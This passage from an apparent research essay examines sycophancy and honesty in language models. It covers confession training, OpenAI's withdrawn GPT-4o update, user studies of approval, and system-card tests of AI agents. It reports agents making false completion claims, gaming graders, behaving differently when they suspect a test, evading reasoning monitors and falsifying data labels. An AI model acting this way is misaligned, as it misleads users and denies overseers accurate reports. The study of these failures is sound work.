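Sycophancy probably has no single internal signal. In Gupta and colleagues' models, the direction for following a user's suggestion differed from the direction for sticking to an answer falsely attributed to the model, and in Llama 3.1 the two were opposed. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) likewise finds that different kinds of sycophancy occupy separate regions of a model's internal state, and that the internal signs don't always match the model's behavior. Some sycophantic answers may therefore be distortions in the sense used for human agents, while others may be honest reports of a belief that the user has just changed.

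### Making an admission free

In nearly all these experiments, the answer graded for approval is also the model's report on its own work. A model that cuts a corner and admits it will tend to score lower than one that cuts the same corner and keeps quiet, so penalising disclosure can teach a model to conceal. The training method most like a promise not to punish bad news tries to score the answer and the report separately.

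*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a method for training a model to report honestly on its own answers. The model first answers as usual, and the answer gets its usual reward. The model is then asked to write a second document, the confession, in which it must state which instructions applied, whether its answer met them in letter and spirit, and where it was unsure. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

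For example, suppose a grader gives 1 to a program that looks finished, but would give 0.2 if it knew that the program passes its tests only by a trick. A model that admits the trick in its answer loses 0.8. If it admits the trick in a separate confession instead, the answer keeps its 1 and the confession earns a further reward for being true. In the adviser example, this would mean that P falls to zero for anything said in the confession. Denmark's law gave air traffic controllers a similar protection, with more exceptions.

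Levitt and Snyder found that paying for early warnings also rewards slacking. The arrangement also avoids part of this problem, because an honest confession earns the same reward whether it reports a fault or truthfully reports that there was none. A model therefore gains nothing by misbehaving to have something to confess.

Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, in this way. They tested it in situations designed to make it invent facts, break instructions, scheme or use tricks to earn reward. When the model had lied or left out a fault in its main answer, it often admitted this in its confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. Averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

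The 4.4% figure is hard to interpret without the rate of misbehaviour. If the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, it failed to confess to about 9% of those violations. If it broke them in a tenth of cases, it failed to confess to 44%. The word "modestly" also implies that much of the honesty existed before this training and came from simply asking, in a separate document, what had gone wrong. People in the MUM experiment likewise delivered bad news once someone prompted them.

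Most of the failures seem to have come more from confusion than from concealment, as the model had not recognised that its answer was wrong. A model can't confess a fault it doesn't represent, so confessions would do little about Wen and colleagues' programs if the model really had no internal sign that they were flawed. They would do just as little when a user's opinion has shifted a model's estimate, because the model could honestly say it had nothing to confess.

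The method also relies on a grader that can tell an honest confession from a false one. If the grader can't detect the fault either, a false "I followed all instructions" gets the same reward as an honest confession. Joglekar and colleagues assume that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession's reward, because a convincing cover story takes more work, and they found the most support for this where the misbehaviour was blatant. Because the main answer keeps its reward, training continues to reinforce the trick. A developer who wants to stop the trick has to change how answers are scored without using confessions to lower the scores of the answers they describe, because that would again penalise admissions.

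## Observations of deployed assistants and AI agents

Williams and Carroll trained models on ratings from simulated users. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on ratings from real users, and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

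OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which a copy on Longterm Wiki dates to 29 April, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed three days later and was more detailed and more cautious.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

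The GPT-4o update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on fixed sets of test prompts, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but did not require new versions to pass a test for it. It released the update because of the trial users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

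The testers had given mildly unwelcome advice, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone punished them for it. The company followed favourable trial figures over the testers' vague warning. But those figures also measured approval, since such trials record thumbs-up clicks, preferences between pairs of answers and how much people use the model. Such trials are likely to miss faults that users enjoy, and training on the same clicks is likely to produce those faults.

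The episode supports the claim that users' ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but it can't show how much. Isolating the new signal's effect would require a version with the other changes but without that signal, and neither post describes one. The recovery doesn't isolate the effect either, because restoring the old version removed all the changes at once.

The rise in sycophancy may not have a single cause. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point higher than agreement with a false claim, the thumbs signal reduces that lead by 0.6, and the other changes together reduce it by another 0.6. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, with a base policy that agrees 40% of the time and β = 2, training without any of the changes lowers agreement to 8%. With only the thumbs signal, or only the other changes, agreement ends at 23%, still below the original 40%. With everything included, it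 rises to 50%. In this example, dropping either the thumbs signal or the other changes would have prevented the rise above 40%. A developer who measured sycophancy after each change would have noticed the increase from 8% to 23%.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give testers' impressions more weight and offer some updates to volunteers first. It also said that it would block a release over problems such as deception even when users' reactions looked good, which is a commitment in the sense used for human principals. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help mainly when users eventually discover that an answer misled them.

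### Whether users reward agreement

OpenAI's trial measured how much users liked a whole model. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested users' reactions to approval in particular. They ran two experiments and added a third in the published version (2026), for a total of 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either approved of the writer's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table gives the effect of approval compared with disapproval,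 in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| | First imagined dispute experiment | Second imagined dispute experiment | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

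People also trusted the approving source more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the source more highly when told it was human, but approval swayed them about equally in both cases.

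By a rough calculation, training on ratings like these could raise agreement from 40% to about 58%. The margin of error in the live conversations implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen approving conversation would be rated higher than a randomly chosen disapproving one about 59% of the time. Entering that preference in Shapira and colleagues' formula, with the same starting point of 40% and β = 2, gives the 58% estimate.

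Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval but had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live conversations, the disapproving model condemned whatever the user described, so it was presumably unfair to some users and may have deserved its lower ratings. The experiments with imagined disputes are better evidence that people reward mistaken agreement, because participants preferred approval even though the criticism matched the forum's verdict. Without a neutral condition, we also can't tell how much of the difference in people's certainty came from approval making them surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure.

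Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study didn't seem to notice the flattery. Those who had talked to the approving model described it as objective or fair about as often as those who had talked to the disapproving one. Participants learned only afterwards that the researchers had fixed the model's attitude in advance. In Robin and colleagues' experiment, superiors gave less weight to agreement when they knew that workers could change their opinions.

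Between March and August 2025, the researchers also tested how readily eleven existing models approve of people's actions. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a version of GPT-4o from before the withdrawn update. On 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The human rate was 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. That comparison excludes answers that took no explicit position, so a typical model's rate is based on 885 of its 3,027 answers.

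This evidence covers only a single conversation and what people said they would do next. Users of the withdrawn GPT-4o update had used it for several days, and OpenAI lists their feedback among the signals it was watching when it decided to act. People may enjoy each flattering answer but still tire of an assistant that always flatters them. Or most users may have been content while a minority complained loudly. Only records of what the same people do over weeks or months could distinguish between these possibilities.

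### AI agents that report on their own work

An AI agent that writes software or searches for information usually finishes by telling the user what it did. Developers now test whether these reports are true and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks when it is released.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers two such tests. In the first, OpenAI counts misleading statements in the agent's final message after a coding task, including false claims to have completed an action, checked a result, used a tool or left work running in the background. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made them four times as often as Astra. In the second, the agent gets a question that calls for a web search, but the search tool doesn't work, and the agent fails if its final message doesn't mention this. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and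 left out its usual instructions against it, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

The tests in Anthropic's system cards for Claude models from the spring of 2026 define honesty differently. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for several of them. One test checks whether the model invents the output of a tool it doesn't have, and another checks whether it corrects a false assumption in the user's question. A third, MASK, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. MASK comes closest to measuring distortion as defined for human agents, because it compares a report with something like a belief. The failure rates in the table are 100% minus Anthropic's scores.

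| Test | What counts as failure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken search tool (OpenAI) | Not mentioning that search was unavailable | GPT-5.6 Sol: 77.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 1.6% |
| Missing tool (Anthropic) | Inventing a result from a tool the model lacks | Claude Haiku 4.5: 38.2% | Claude Mythos Preview: 15.2% |
| False assumptions (Anthropic) | Not correcting the user | Claude Opus 4.6: 24.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
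| MASK (Anthropic) | Contradicting under pressure what the model otherwise states | Claude Opus 4.5: 4.6% | Claude Mythos Preview: 4.6% |

The largest improvements are in admitting that a tool is missing or broken. Correcting the user, the closest of these tests to giving unwelcome advice, improved much less. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to correct the user 22.8% of the time, according to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), and Anthropic's expert testers still found it prone to sycophancy.

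The companies' figures can't be ranked because each company wrote its own questions and definition of failure. Sources also define "sycophancy" differently. Cheng and colleagues count any endorsement of the user's actions as sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for a model that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, which is a claim about the model's aim and not just its answers.

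OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed the search test ten times as often as Astra. Later in September, after slightly updating its tests, it reported the rates in the table, which put the ratio at almost 50. When one rate is close to zero, a small change in the test can multiply the apparent improvement.

### Fewer faults, or faults that are harder to see

To estimate how Astra and Sol behave in realistic work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had each model write a new ending, with another model simulating the tools. A monitoring program then read each model's reasoning and flagged misbehaviour. It raised minor flags, for faults such as overstating confidence or success, on 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. It raised serious flags on 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's.

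A drop in flags, like a drop in a hospital's reported errors, can mean that fewer faults occurred or that fewer were detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught Astra's minor faults 30% less often than Sol's, that alone would account for the drop in minor flags. The drop in serious flags is harder to explain this way, because the monitor would have had to catch Astra's serious faults less than half as often as Sol's, and many of those faults involve conspicuous actions such as deleting data or switching off a monitoring system.

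Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check cannot exclude cases where a model suspected a test without putting it into words.

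Apollo Research, an outside organisation, found a higher rate of suspicion across its own tests of Astra, with the model's reasoning mentioning being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one test, which involved labelling data for a study of AI welfare, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. In response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claim to a person or withheld a correction. Apollo, which had three days for the work, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

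Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs whose instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI systems. This suggests that the falsification had more to do with the subject of the study than with pleasing whoever assigned the work. The desire for approval is therefore not the only possible cause of false reports.

### Why a false report doesn't reveal its cause

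An agent that claims a broken program works may have misread the test results. Incompetence is a weaker explanation for Sol's silence about the search tool, because noticing that a search has failed is much easier than answering most questions that require a search.

Training could produce that silence without any human judge. Suppose an automatic grader gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and a guess is right 20% of the time. Guessing then scores 0.2 on average, while admitting that the search failed scores 0. Human raters who see only a confident final message could teach the same habit, as in Lang and colleagues' model. The 77.8% failure rate fits both explanations equally well.

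OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading the user's instructions too permissively, rather than to a wish to please. Either kind of training could reward both tendencies. The system card also can't show which change made Astra's reports more honest, because OpenAI says it changed everything from the mixture of text used in early training to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

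Developers are also agents here, since they write and run the tests and report the results to customers and governments who could respond badly. OpenAI published some unwelcome findings, including the decline in how much Astra's reasoning reveals. Six days after the release, it also expanded the card's discussion of its limitations, adding that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. These disclosures are reasons to take the card seriously, but outsiders can't tell which tests a developer ran but didn't report.

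### Written rules on candour

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. The 11 April 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. Two weeks later, the company released the update that broke this rule. OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough" without good tests of whether a model meets them.

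OpenAI now trains its models, including Astra, on a large set of examples of how the Model Spec applies in practice. Anthropic assesses whether Claude follows its constitution on 15 dimensions, including honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Such an assessment can show whether a model's behaviour matches the document, but a developer would have to compare models trained with and without the document to show that it changed their behaviour, and these cards report no such comparison.

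The evidence that a rule works is better when the model can read it during the task. OpenAI first responded to the GPT-4o problem by rewriting the system prompt. It says this removed much of the harm before it restored the old version of the model, but it gives no measurements. For Astra, OpenAI measured the effect of a written policy on when an agent should stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In simulated office work designed to invite mistakes, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its overall rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's overall rate was already 3.4% without the policy and fell only to 3.0% with it. However, the policy concerns asking permission, so an agent could follow it and still give a false account of its work afterwards.
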